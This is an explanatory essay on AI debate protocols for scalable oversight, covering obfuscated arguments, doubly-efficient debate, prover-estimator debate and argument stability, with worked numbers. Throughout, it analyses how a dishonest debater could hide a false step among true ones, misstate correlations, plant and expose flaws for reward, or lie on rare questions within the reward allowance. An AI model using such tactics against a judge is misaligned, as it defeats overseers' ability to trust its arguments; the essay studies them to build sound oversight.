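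One false leaf refutes a debater who says 100% but not one who says 99.99%. Even if 99.99% were right, 3,000 checks would have a 26% chance of finding at least one false leaf. With 10,000 checks, trainers would expect one false leaf if the debater were right and ten if the true rate were 99.9%. They could set the limit at five false leaves and seldom be wrong in either case.

The reward signal is similarly weak. When 99.9% of leaves are true, a debater who says 99.99% scores an average of 0.0014 nats lower per checked leaf than one who says 99.9%. This gap would take about 11,000 checks to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 300 in the earlier example of 98% against 99.99%.

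All these numbers hold only if the judge never makes a mistake about a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, 3,000 checks will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures. Trainers would need more than 40,000 checks to detect the extra failures, and they would also have to know the judge's error rate very accurately. Judges who can't reach 99% confidence on a leaf are poorly suited to measuring an error rate of 0.1%.

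A debater can also hide its false steps among many true ones. If it obfuscates in only one debate in a hundred and argues correctly in the rest, one leaf in 100,000 is false, and trainers need about 300,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. They could do better by checking suspicious debates more often, but they would need a way to recognize them.

Pooling works less well against a debater who states the right probability for each step but lies about whether errors occur together. Such a debater gives each step 99.9% and is right 99.9% of the time, so its calibration record is perfect. To give the conclusion 99.9% as well, it must claim that if one step is wrong, the others are too. Once trainers find a false leaf, they can test this claim by checking a few other leaves in the same argument. If those are true, the errors don't all occur together.

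The debater can then fall back on claiming that mistakes are independent, which lets it give the conclusion a probability of 36.8%. In the obfuscated argument, the correct probability is 0%. To tell the two cases apart by checking pairs of leaves, trainers would have to look for pairs from the same argument in which both leaves are false. About one pair in a million would be like this if mistakes are independent, and none would be if every argument has exactly one false leaf. Trainers would need to check about three million pairs for a 95% chance of seeing the difference.

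### The cost to true arguments

The coherence check prevents one kind of deception when conditional probabilities are on record. A debater can no longer describe each of 1,000 steps as slightly uncertain and the whole chain as nearly certain. If it gives each step 99.9%, assuming the earlier ones are true, it must give the chain 36.8%. To give the chain 99%, it must average about 99.999% per step. Pooling can expose this much bolder claim if the debater's steps actually fail one time in a thousand.

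The same multiplication applies to the cautious debater with a sound argument. All 1,000 of its steps are true, but if it honestly gives each one 99.9% on this basis, it can't claim more than 36.8% for the chain. It may have other reasons to believe the conclusion, but the judge can't learn them from this argument. To guarantee at least 90% for the conclusion, the doubts about the steps must add up to no more than ten percentage points, which allows an average doubt of only one in 10,000 per step. The debater must be that reliable, know that it is, and persuade a judge who may find it hard to reach even 99% confidence.

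Experts rarely hold their beliefs as a series of steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano thought that people can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can support to 90% with such steps. Experts can reason in a few steps by using concepts they may trust from long experience. To convince a layperson, they must replace each concept with a longer explanation, and every added step introduces a little more doubt.

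AI systems may have the same difficulty with what they learn from data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a system that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the system could claim a success rate for the rule on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either number. But an efficient system won't have kept a record of how the rule did on every example. The system can be right to trust the rule and still have only rough estimates to offer at each step.

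Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a dishonest opponent could use such uncertainty. When a claim rests on many subclaims, the opponent can be badly wrong about the claim but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, and still give nearly consistent probabilities. In a sound 1,000-step argument, the opponent can deny the conclusion completely by assigning a 0.1% doubt to each step. If the judge then checks a step and finds it true, the opponent's log penalty is 0.001 nats.

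## What if every step's probability is written down and open to challenge?

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a debate in which one debater writes out the whole argument with a probability for every step, and the other may stop the argument at any step. The judge then tests that step's probability by putting the same question to many people. With enough answers, the judge can tell whether a doubt of even a tenth of a percentage point is justified, which is impossible from a single check.

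"Doubly-efficient" means the honest debater and the judge both do a limited amount of work. The honest debater can win even against a liar with unlimited computation.

### How the debate runs

The debaters argue about the result of a procedure, which is a list of instructions in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The procedure is to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. People will disagree about which flaws are clear, so the second step has no definite answer.

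When a step is a yes-or-no question for human judgment, its probability is the chance that a randomly chosen person would answer yes (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024). A debater who states 75% for "this study has a clear flaw" is predicting that three people in four would agree. The judge can test this prediction without knowing whether the study is flawed. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake about a study, a debater who predicts that mistake will still pass the test.

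Since people's answers vary, the procedure can end differently each time someone runs it. The first debater claims that it ends in "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and the second disputes this. The theorem covers questions where the true frequency is above two thirds or below one third. The debaters take the steps in order and do the following at each one.

1. The first debater states the probability of a "yes", given the earlier answers that this step depends on.
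2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, they record "yes", and otherwise "no".
3. The second debater lets the debate continue or stops it.

If the stated probability is 75% and the debaters' random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so they record "yes". The remainder is evenly spread between 0 and 1 if at least one debater picks its number honestly. Each number comes from a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the other number, so neither side can adjust its choice to get the answer it wants.

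If the second debater stops the debate, the judge collects answers to the disputed question and compares the share of "yes" answers with the stated probability. The second debater wins if the gap reaches a set tolerance; otherwise, the first wins. If nobody stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step decides it.

Under the conditioning rule, the judge couldn't score a late step without checking all the earlier ones. Recording an answer at each step removes that need, because the judge can ask people what they would say given the earlier answers. If one of the earlier probabilities was wrong, the second debater should have stopped the debate there.

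### How far small errors can add up

A dishonest debater could still misstate every probability by less than the tolerance. The damage depends on the procedure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it with a number K. Let O stand for the probabilities with which people really answer each question, and O′ for any other set of probabilities. The procedure is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every input,

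|P(final "yes" under O) − P(final "yes" under O′)| ≤ K × (the largest gap between O and O′ on any one question).

If each answer's probability moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, the probability of the final result moves by at most K times 0.1 points.

Suppose a procedure picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports that person's answer. Changing everyone's probability by 0.1 percentage points changes the result by at most 0.1 percentage points, so K is 1. Now suppose an argument succeeds only if people accept all 1,000 of its steps, and they are certain to accept each one. Lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% lowers the argument's chance of success from 100% to 36.8%. Much smaller reductions lower it by almost exactly 1,000 times their size, so K is 1,000.

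Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with a procedure that reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. If all 1,000 people are certain to say no, the result will be "even". If each has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the chance of "odd" rises to 43%. They argue that computing such a result accurately is hardly meaningful, because nobody can know people's answers precisely enough.

That judgment is fair for odd and even counts, but arguments whose steps are all necessary are common. The paper opens with the example of a legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is acceptable, K can be as large as the number of passages.

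### The tolerance and what it costs

The rules set d to 150 × K, rounded up to a whole number, and set the judge's tolerance to 1/(4d). For K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. A debater who states 75% therefore passes only if the measured share is between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

The second debater makes its own estimate of each probability and stops when the two estimates differ by 1/(2d) or more. It will almost certainly notice a misstatement of 3/(4d), which is half a percentage point when K is 1, and the judge will almost certainly confirm it. Smaller misstatements may get through at every step, but their combined effect is the same as replacing O with an O′ that differs from it by less than 1/d on every question. That changes the final probability by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150, so a dishonest debater can gain less than 0.7 percentage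 points from these small misstatements.

This is why the tolerance has to shrink as K grows. If the second debater let through an error of half a percentage point at every step of the argument that needs all 1,000 steps, the chance of success could fall from 100% to 0.7%. With K = 1,000, the rules require the second debater to catch errors as small as 1/200,000.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters still have some freedom within the tolerance even when the verdict is correct, though a check across rounds narrows that freedom.

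Measuring a probability this precisely takes a great many answers. The judge collects

r = 192 d² log 100.

The proof shows where this number comes from. An honest first debater's estimate is within 1/(8d) of the truth with high probability. If the judge's estimate is too, the two differ by less than 1/(4d) and the honest debater passes. The proof uses a standard bound, that the average of N independent yes-or-no answers misses the true probability by s or more with a chance below

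2e^(−s²N/3).

Setting s to 1/(8d) and N to r makes the exponent −log 100. The proof requires the chance of a miss to be below 2%, and 2e^(−log 100) is 2% with the natural logarithm but 27% with base 10. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.605, which gives the following figures.

| K | d | Judge's tolerance | Answers needed for one disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
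| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 1/600,000 | 19.9 trillion |

At ten seconds per answer, 19.9 million answers take about 55,000 hours. For K = 1,000, the judge would need well over two thousand answers to one question from every person alive.

Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound of the same kind, gives the same 2% with a sixth as many answers, or 3.3 million for K = 1. The number of answers still grows with K², because halving the tolerance always takes about four times as many.

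Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the method saves the judge work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. The alternative is to run the procedure once with real people, which takes at most one answer per step. With the paper's constants, a disputed debate takes fewer answers than this only if the procedure has more than about 20 million steps, even when K is 1. For the argument that needs all 1,000 steps, running the procedure takes at most 1,000 answers, while a disputed debate takes 19.9 trillion. The judge collects the answers for a disputed debate only when the second debater stops the debate, but a dishonest second debater can do that at any time.

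### What the theorem guarantees

The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. The proof starts from the two-thirds threshold and subtracts 1/150, which is the most that small errors can lower the win rate, and a little more for unlucky samples. A 60% win rate is enough to make honesty the better strategy in training. The majority verdict from about 130 debates on the same question would be right 99% of the time.

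Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the proof. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the checked version counts only the questions put to human judgment and leaves out other computation, but it proves a slightly stronger theorem. It also uses different constants, which they tell readers to trust over the paper's own. Irving, announcing it in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), called the paper "just a baby step".

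Judging takes so much work because the answers are uncertain. When every step has a definite answer, the first debater writes out the argument, the second points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that step, once, however long the argument is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge can then decide a computation of a million elementary operations by reading about 23 bits, most of which locate the alleged mistake. Their proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and they list limited debaters and human judgment as open problems.

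Some other methods need a similar condition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI system that proves its answer to the judge. One of the paper's methods requires the result to stay the same when a small fraction of the answers change, because the judge would have to check every answer if the result depended on all of them being right. Prover-estimator debate has its own version of the condition, called stability.

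Chen and colleagues suggest making procedures more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose 90% of people would accept each of 1,000 necessary steps. If one person judged each step, the argument would almost never succeed. If the majority of 25 people decided each step, it would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, and K would be about 6.5. A disputed step would still take over 800 million answers under the paper's constants. But K depends on the procedure's design as well as on the question.

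### The whole argument on paper

This method avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring that a person could judge every step. In the factoring example, the dishonest debater must write out each division instead of claiming that whole intervals contain no factor of N. For N = 8051, that takes 88 divisions, from 2 to 89, and the honest debater finds the false one by doing them all. RSA-2048 could take around 10^308, so the dishonest debater can't finish its argument and the honest debater never has to guess which step is false.

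The same requirement excludes true arguments that are too long to write out. The honest debater has to work through every step, so its computing budget limits the length of the argument. In the proof, the debater estimates each probability by simulating people's answers. For K = 1 and 1,000 steps, this takes about 50 million simulated answers per step, or 50 billion in all. An AI system could state the probabilities directly, but they would have to be accurate to about a twelfth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may be overestimating how well AI systems can predict human judgments.

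AI systems may also reach an answer in far fewer steps than a person would need to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into steps that people can judge. The post argues that a version people can judge should exist and be at most polynomially longer, because human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations. That version could still be far too long. If its length were the square of the original's, a million steps would become a trillion.

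The debaters could shorten the argument by writing out only part of it, but this would make obfuscated arguments possible again. The first debater would give the million-step version, the second would pick one step, and the first would expand only that step into a million smaller ones. The first debater would then write two million steps instead of a trillion, but the second would again have to know which step to pick. In slides presenting their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments as future work, along with questions that human judges systematically get wrong.

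In their later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call writing out the full argument "a significant sacrifice". In their code review example, the debater who wrote the program would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They instead propose prover-estimator debate, which lets the debaters expand only a small part of the argument.

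## How does prover-estimator debate use probabilities against obfuscation?

Under the earlier rules, the honest side loses to an obfuscated argument because it has to name the false step and can't. Prover-estimator debate puts that burden on the side making the argument. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then has to bet that a particular probability is too high or too low. If the argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate, the prover can only guess which bet to make.

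Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain this with an example from code review. Suppose the prover has written a program that fails in some way neither the prover nor the estimator can pinpoint. The estimator gives low probabilities to the prover's claims about the code, and the prover cannot reliably identify a probability that is unreasonably low.

The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had tried a different approach, in which the second debater could respond to each split of a problem by demanding the solution to a related problem. The second debater had planted the answer to that problem, so if the first debater failed to find it, this would show that it couldn't solve problems of that kind. The approach works in some of the post's examples and fails in others. Prover-estimator debate doesn't need this test, because nobody has to establish whether the subclaims can be solved.

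### The rules

Trainers first choose a number ρ ≥ 1 that limits how fragile an honest argument may be. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most e, the probability that these imply for the claim may be off by at most ρ × e. Let r stand for 1/ρ and d for the number of times the prover breaks up a claim. Since July 2026, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem, the rules have been as follows.

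1. The prover answers the question yes or no.
2. The estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns this into a yes or a no, so that 70% gives "yes" seven times in ten. If the draw agrees with the prover's answer, the prover receives r^(d+1).
3. Rounds count down from d to 1. In round k, the prover bets on p, the estimator's latest probability. The bet b is −1 for "too high", 0 for "about right" and +1 for "too low". The prover then breaks the claim into q subclaims.
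4. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the 2^q possible combinations of answers.
5. A random draw picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance determines whether the claim would be true if those answers were right. Let v be 1 if it would and 0 if not. The prover receives r^k × b × (v − p).
6. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.
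7. In round 0 the claim is a leaf. The prover bets once more, the judge decides the leaf, and the prover receives b × (v − p), where v is now the judge's verdict.

The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. At the leaf, the prover must supply the evidence the leaf refers to without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took.

Nothing is checked against the truth before round 0. The average value of v is the probability that the estimator's own distribution implies for the claim, so the reward in rule 5 checks whether two of the estimator's statements are consistent with each other. The prover gains from an inconsistency only if it predicted the direction, so an estimator loses nothing on average from small, random inconsistencies. This makes slight incoherence in honest systems less of a problem, although a prover could learn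 to exploit inconsistencies that always go the same way.

The bet also replaces the proper scoring rule. Suppose both sides believe a leaf is 60% likely to be true, and the estimator says 65%. The prover bets "too high" and gains 0.05 on average. The Brier score would penalize the same misstatement by only 0.0025 because it squares the error. The estimator still does best by stating its real belief, but the bet penalizes a small misstatement much more, provided the prover can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

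### A small debate in numbers

Suppose a claim counts as established when at least three of its four subclaims are true, each subclaim depends on four leaves by the same rule, and all the claims and leaves are true. To make the top claim look false, the estimator must make at least two subclaims look false at once, so an error of e on each subclaim can shift the claim by at most 2e. That gives ρ = 2 and r = 1/2. With d = 2, the initial reward is 1/8, and the weights are 1/4 in round 2, 1/2 in round 1 and 1 at the leaf.

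The prover truthfully answers yes. If the estimator says 100% and stays honest, the prover collects 0.125 and nothing more.

Suppose the estimator says 40%. The random draw agrees with the prover 40% of the time, so the initial reward averages 0.05. In round 2 the prover bets "too low" and presents its four subclaims. The estimator can stay consistent by assigning a 60% chance that exactly two of them are false, with every pair equally likely. This still gives the main claim a 40% probability, so the prover gains nothing on average. But the estimator now gives each subclaim a 70% probability, and the prover knows that each is true.

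The prover picks one claim and bets "too low" again. The estimator repeats the trick by assigning a 30% chance that two of the four leaves are false, so each leaf gets an 85% probability of being true. The prover bets "too low" on one leaf, the judge finds it true, and the prover receives 0.15. The prover's total averages 0.20, compared with 0.125 against an honest estimator.

The estimator can't reduce this loss by giving up the lie sooner.

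| When the estimator becomes honest | Initial reward | Round 2 | Round 1 | Leaf | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| In round 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| In round 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Never | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The estimator can halve its error in each round, from 60 points to 30 to 15, by spreading it over more subclaims. The weights double to make up for this. If every round and the leaf carried a weight of 1/4, an estimator that lied to the end would lose only 0.0375 at the leaf. The prover's total would then be 0.0875, and the estimator would do better by lying than by being honest.

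### Why an honest prover comes out ahead

The general argument works the same way. The honest prover answers truthfully, always bets toward the truth, and picks the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off. Let e_d be the estimator's error on the original claim, and e_(k−1) its error on the subclaim that the prover picks in round k. The estimator's distribution in round k implies a probability for the current claim that is at most ρ × e_(k−1) from the truth. Its earlier probability for that claim was off by e_k. The prover therefore gains at least

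r^k × (e_k − ρ e_(k−1)) = r^k e_k − r^(k−1) e_(k−1),

because r × ρ = 1. When these gains are added up over rounds d to 1, everything cancels except r^d e_d − e_0. The leaf pays the prover e_0. The initial reward averages r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d), so the prover's total is at least

r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e_d.

In the example, this is 0.125 + 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.20. The second term is never negative, so the estimator does best by being right about the original claim.

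This is the completeness half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem. It has two conditions: the argument must be stable with the chosen ρ, and the prover must know the right answer to every subclaim in it. If each condition holds for all but a fraction γ of questions, then on all but 2γ of them the honest prover's expected reward V satisfies

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does and however much computation it has.

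The reward is small and shrinks with each additional round, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to make training practical. They estimate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d instead of q^d. With ten levels (d = 10), four subclaims per level (q = 4) and ρ = 2, that is about a thousand debates instead of a million.

### One flaw that neither side can find

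Suppose a dishonest prover argues for a conclusion that both it and the estimator know is false. The conclusion depends on all ten of the prover's subclaims. One of them is false, and neither side has any idea which.

The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0%, then gives 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. That distribution also implies 0% for the conclusion, so the prover gains nothing in this round.

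Each subclaim now stands at 90%. If the subclaims are leaves, the prover picks one and bets "too low". Nine times in ten the leaf is true and the prover gains 0.1. The tenth time it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting "too high" reverses the signs and also averages zero.

If the prover instead splits the chosen subclaim into ten leaves and hides the flaw just as well, the estimator assigns a 90% probability to all ten being true and a 1% probability to each leaf being the only false one. Each leaf then has a 99% probability of being true, so a bet on a true leaf gains only 0.01. With q subclaims per level, the usual gain is about 1/q after one level of obfuscation and 1/q² after two.

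Under the older rules, the dishonest side would win 99 out of 100 of these two-level debates. Under the new rules, it gains 0.01 in each of those 99 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is exactly zero. That zero average protects the estimator more than the shrinking of the rewards does, because honest rewards also become tiny in long debates, and a dishonest prover with even a small average gain might do better than an honest one.

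The estimator can choose a joint distribution in which mistakes are independent or one in which exactly one step is false, and nobody has to decide which is right. If the estimator chooses the wrong one, the prover must know how the probabilities are wrong to benefit from the error.

### Probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth

The ten subclaims are an easy case because the prover is completely ignorant. Suppose instead that it can tell that some of the subclaims are true. If the estimator gives 90% to all ten, the prover picks one of those, bets "too low" and gains 0.1 every time. The estimator's probabilities therefore have to reflect everything the prover could use to bet against them.

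Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this requirement from work on prediction. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considers a population in which half the people are certain to have some outcome and half are certain not to. If no efficient procedure can tell the two halves apart, a predictor with limited computation can do no better than give everyone a 50% probability. That probability is wrong for every individual, but no efficient observer could tell the real outcomes from coin flips.

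One illustration of the general idea is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files that contain either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's predicted probabilities. The predictions are indistinguishable from reality if the board can't tell which kind of file it has. A stricter version of the audit also shows the board the predictions.

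In a debate, the files are questions with their subclaims, and the board's methods are tests that use the prover's own strategy. Write x for a question and its subclaims, z for a set of answers, and h(x) for the estimator's distribution over those answers. A test f looks at all three and returns a number from −1 to 1. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every available test satisfies

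|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with true answers z − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x)| < δ.

Both averages are over questions as well as answers.

This is much stronger than ordinary calibration. Suppose a calibrated estimator gives 90% to each of 100 claims, ten of which are false. A prover that could recognize five of the false ones would bet "too high" on those and gain 0.9 each time. Dwork and colleagues prove that the stricter audit is equivalent to requiring calibration within every subgroup that the tests can pick out. The estimator must therefore be calibrated on the subclaims that this prover would choose to dispute.

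### How the proof finds a good estimator

The soundness half of the theorem is that, for any prover strategy, some estimator of limited size has such probabilities. The proof constructs these probabilities by online gradient descent, a standard method of repeatedly correcting a guess as new errors appear.

1. Fix the prover's strategy. Give all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability on every question.
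2. Look for a test that distinguishes the current probabilities from the true answers by δ or more on average.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference, and adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

A known guarantee for this method limits the average difference found over T corrections to at most 3√(2^q / T). Every correction started from a difference of at least δ, so there are at most 9 × 2^q / δ² corrections. The estimator is a circuit that applies these corrections in order, querying the prover's strategy as it goes.

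Against such an estimator, the prover wins almost nothing, with an average reward of less than 2δ in each round. A small test can compute the prover's reward from its bet, the drawn answers and the stated probabilities, so replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes the average reward by less than δ. After that replacement, the prover is betting only on whether the estimator's previous probability was above or below the truth. The previous round's probabilities pass that test too, so the bet also gains less than δ on average.

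The remaining source of income is the initial reward, which depends on how often the prover's answer matches the estimator's first draw. By the same reasoning, this is nearly how often the prover is right. For every prover strategy there is therefore an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to

E[V] ≤ P(prover is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance that the analyst chooses. A prover that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 80% of the honest reward plus η. This holds even if its arguments are unstable and full of subclaims that nobody can solve.

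The estimator's circuit has size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits and O(…) leaves out a constant factor. Part of the exponential comes from the number of corrections and part from writing out the whole distribution. The bound doesn't grow with the number of strategies the prover could have chosen from, which matters for neural networks, where that number is enormous.

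Step 2 of the construction, however, compares the estimator's probabilities with the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the procedure "cannot be run", because getting the true answers takes exponential computation. They use it only to count how many corrections are enough. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists and limits its size, but training still has to find that estimator from the rewards alone. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that training did not reliably produce the behavior that the incentives favor at equilibrium.

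The bound is also large. In the example with four subclaims and two rounds, setting the allowance η to 0.00125, one hundredth of the honest reward, permits up to 2.3 billion corrections per round. Increasing the number of subclaims from four to ten multiplies the bound on the circuit by about 655,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a constant that doesn't grow with the question.

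A judge could simply read an argument with 16 leaves, so this estimator would not be needed there. The bound is meant for deep debates, where its growth rate matters most. Since η has to shrink along with the honest reward, the bound grows roughly like ρ^(2d), while the number of leaves grows like q^d. The proven saving over reading every leaf therefore appears only when ρ is below the square root of q. With ρ = 2 and q = 4, the two grow at about the same rate. Real estimators may need far less than the bound allows, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small they can be.

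### What happens at equilibrium

A second theorem combines the two halves. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the prover commits first. Suppose both players are within α of their best possible results, where α is less than ε/ρ^(d+1), and suppose η equals ε/ρ^(d+1). Then

P(prover is right) > 1 − 5ε.

The proof starts with a prover that is wrong on a fraction γ of questions. By soundness, its reward is at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α. If it switched to honesty, it would get at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), where the 2ε allows for questions on which the conditions for completeness fail. If γ were 5ε or more, switching would raise its reward by more than α, so the prover would not have been at equilibrium.

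With ρ = 2, d = 2 and ε = 1%, the prover is right on more than 95% of questions, provided training gets within 0.00125 of the best possible reward. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, training would have to get within about 2.4 millionths. In the smaller debate, failed conditions also must not lower the honest prover's reward by more than 0.0025 points on average. A prover that is confidently mistaken about a leaf can lose a whole point, so it can make such a mistake on only about one question in 400.

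Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that trainers can use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked, because it reaches the level of an honest prover only if the prover is nearly always right. But soundness guarantees only that some estimator keeps a dishonest prover's reward low. If the estimator in use is a poor one, a dishonest prover could get as much reward as an honest one, so trainers would also need evidence that the estimator is close to the best response.

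The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so it doesn't rule out rare lies. A prover could lie on one question in a thousand and gain 0.9 points each time, which would add only 0.0009 to its average, within the allowance of 0.00125. The theorem also doesn't let the judge determine who is right in any particular debate. It would give little reassurance to trainers who care most about a few rare questions.

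The proof fixes the prover's strategy first, then builds the estimator by having that strategy play against itself, so a new prover may need a new estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an estimator close to a best response.

### Does the estimator know what the prover knows?

Soundness also depends on letting the estimator consult the prover's strategy. Suppose a prover plants the false leaf among its ten, and the estimator, not knowing which one it is, gives each leaf 90%. The prover picks the false leaf, bets "too high" and gains 0.9. By answering the original question incorrectly, it loses the initial reward, but with ρ = 2 and a single round, that reward is only 0.25. The prover therefore gets a larger reward for building a false argument and then exposing it than for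 being honest.

A reader, Gurkenglas, asked about this case under the forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving replied that the two sides have the same set of heuristics, meaning that in training they are the same model or similar ones. Gurkenglas objected that this wasn't stated anywhere, and Irving agreed that it should have been explicit. The paper represents the shared heuristics as a set of functions that the estimator may call. Irving was surprised to find that the word "heuristic" was missing from the final text.

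He described the requirement as a "B knows what A knows" invariant, where A is the prover and B is the estimator. He thought the prover shouldn't be able to hide anything if the two are similar and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. He expected that a stronger or very different prover could navigate some arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against.

Even an estimator as capable as the prover would need access to the prover's working. For example, a prover could choose two large primes, multiply them, and build a subclaim on the product. A copy of the same model that saw only the product couldn't recover the primes. Trainers would have to give the estimator the prover's working and make sure it is complete.

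Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the assumptions that may make debate unrealistic, but they are more concerned by the assumption that one of the two systems is truthful. Prover-estimator debate doesn't need to assume truthfulness, since truthfulness follows from the rewards under its theorem. It still partly assumes equal ability, because an honest estimator needs access to whatever the prover knows, although an honest prover can win against an estimator of any power.

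### The same guarantee without stated probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), whose authors include Brown-Cohen, removes several of these limits by dropping the probabilities. The first debater answers true or false for each subclaim. The second debater then checks whether the argument is more fragile than the chosen ρ allows. If it is, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with chances calculated from how the argument combines its subclaims, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

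In the example where three of four subclaims are enough, suppose the first debater says that all four are true. If the claim is false, at least two of the answers are wrong, so picking one at random finds a wrong answer at least half the time. After two rounds, the judge has at least a one in four chance of reaching a leaf that exposes the lie. In general the chance is at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate enough times brings it as close to 1 as needed.

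This method handles the same class of stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for each question separately and doesn't depend on who commits first. The second debater only has to understand the argument's structure. It doesn't need to know which answers are false or to have access to the first debater's thinking, and a debater that has planted a flaw gains nothing by remembering where it is. Li and colleagues add that training should be much more stable when each side has a strategy that is best whatever the other side does.

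They also prove that no method can do substantially better on these arguments if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. To be right 90% of the time when ρ is 4 and d is 5, a checker would need at least 820 human answers, even if it could see the whole argument and had an honest debater's help. In their protocol, the second debater picks subclaims without using its knowledge of the subject. Whether that knowledge could be used to handle more fragile arguments is an open problem.

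## Which true arguments does this defense reject?

Prover-estimator debate fails to reward a true claim when every argument for it is fragile, meaning that one or two wrong subclaims would overturn the conclusion. For example, a long proof that needs all of its steps does badly even when every step is correct, while a finding that most of a large literature supports does well. Trainers decide how much fragility to allow when they set ρ, and allowing more makes training slower.

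### Measuring fragility

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of its subclaims can change the claim's probability by at most ρ × e, whatever joint distribution the estimator gives.

An estimator trying to discredit a true claim can choose which subclaims fail together, so it will look for the pattern that does the most damage while keeping each subclaim's probability almost right.

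The estimator can build such a pattern from sensitive blocks, which are sets of subclaims whose answers, if flipped together, would reverse the verdict on the claim. If it always flips one sensitive block, the claim always comes out wrong, but it can vary the block to make the highest chance of error on any subclaim as low as possible. If that chance is 1/ρ, then ρ is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. This measure comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Li and colleagues use the fact that limiting fractional block sensitivity is equivalent to requiring stability.

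In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published studies on it are correct and support it. Suppose 66 of 99 studies do. To overturn the claim, an estimator must make 17 of those 66 look wrong. If it picks the 17 at random, each study is wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. As the number of studies grows, ρ approaches 4, the figure they give for a two-thirds majority.

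If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one wrong study overturns it. The estimator can spread that single failure over all 50, giving each a 2% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 50. The same applies to a proof that needs all q of its steps. One false step invalidates the proof, so the estimator can give each step a 1/q chance of being false, and ρ is q.

| Supporting studies out of 99 | Wrong ones needed to overturn the claim | ρ |
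|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 65 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

If trainers set ρ to 4, a true claim with 65 supporting studies narrowly fails to qualify for the guarantee, even though those studies outnumber the opposing ones by almost two to one.

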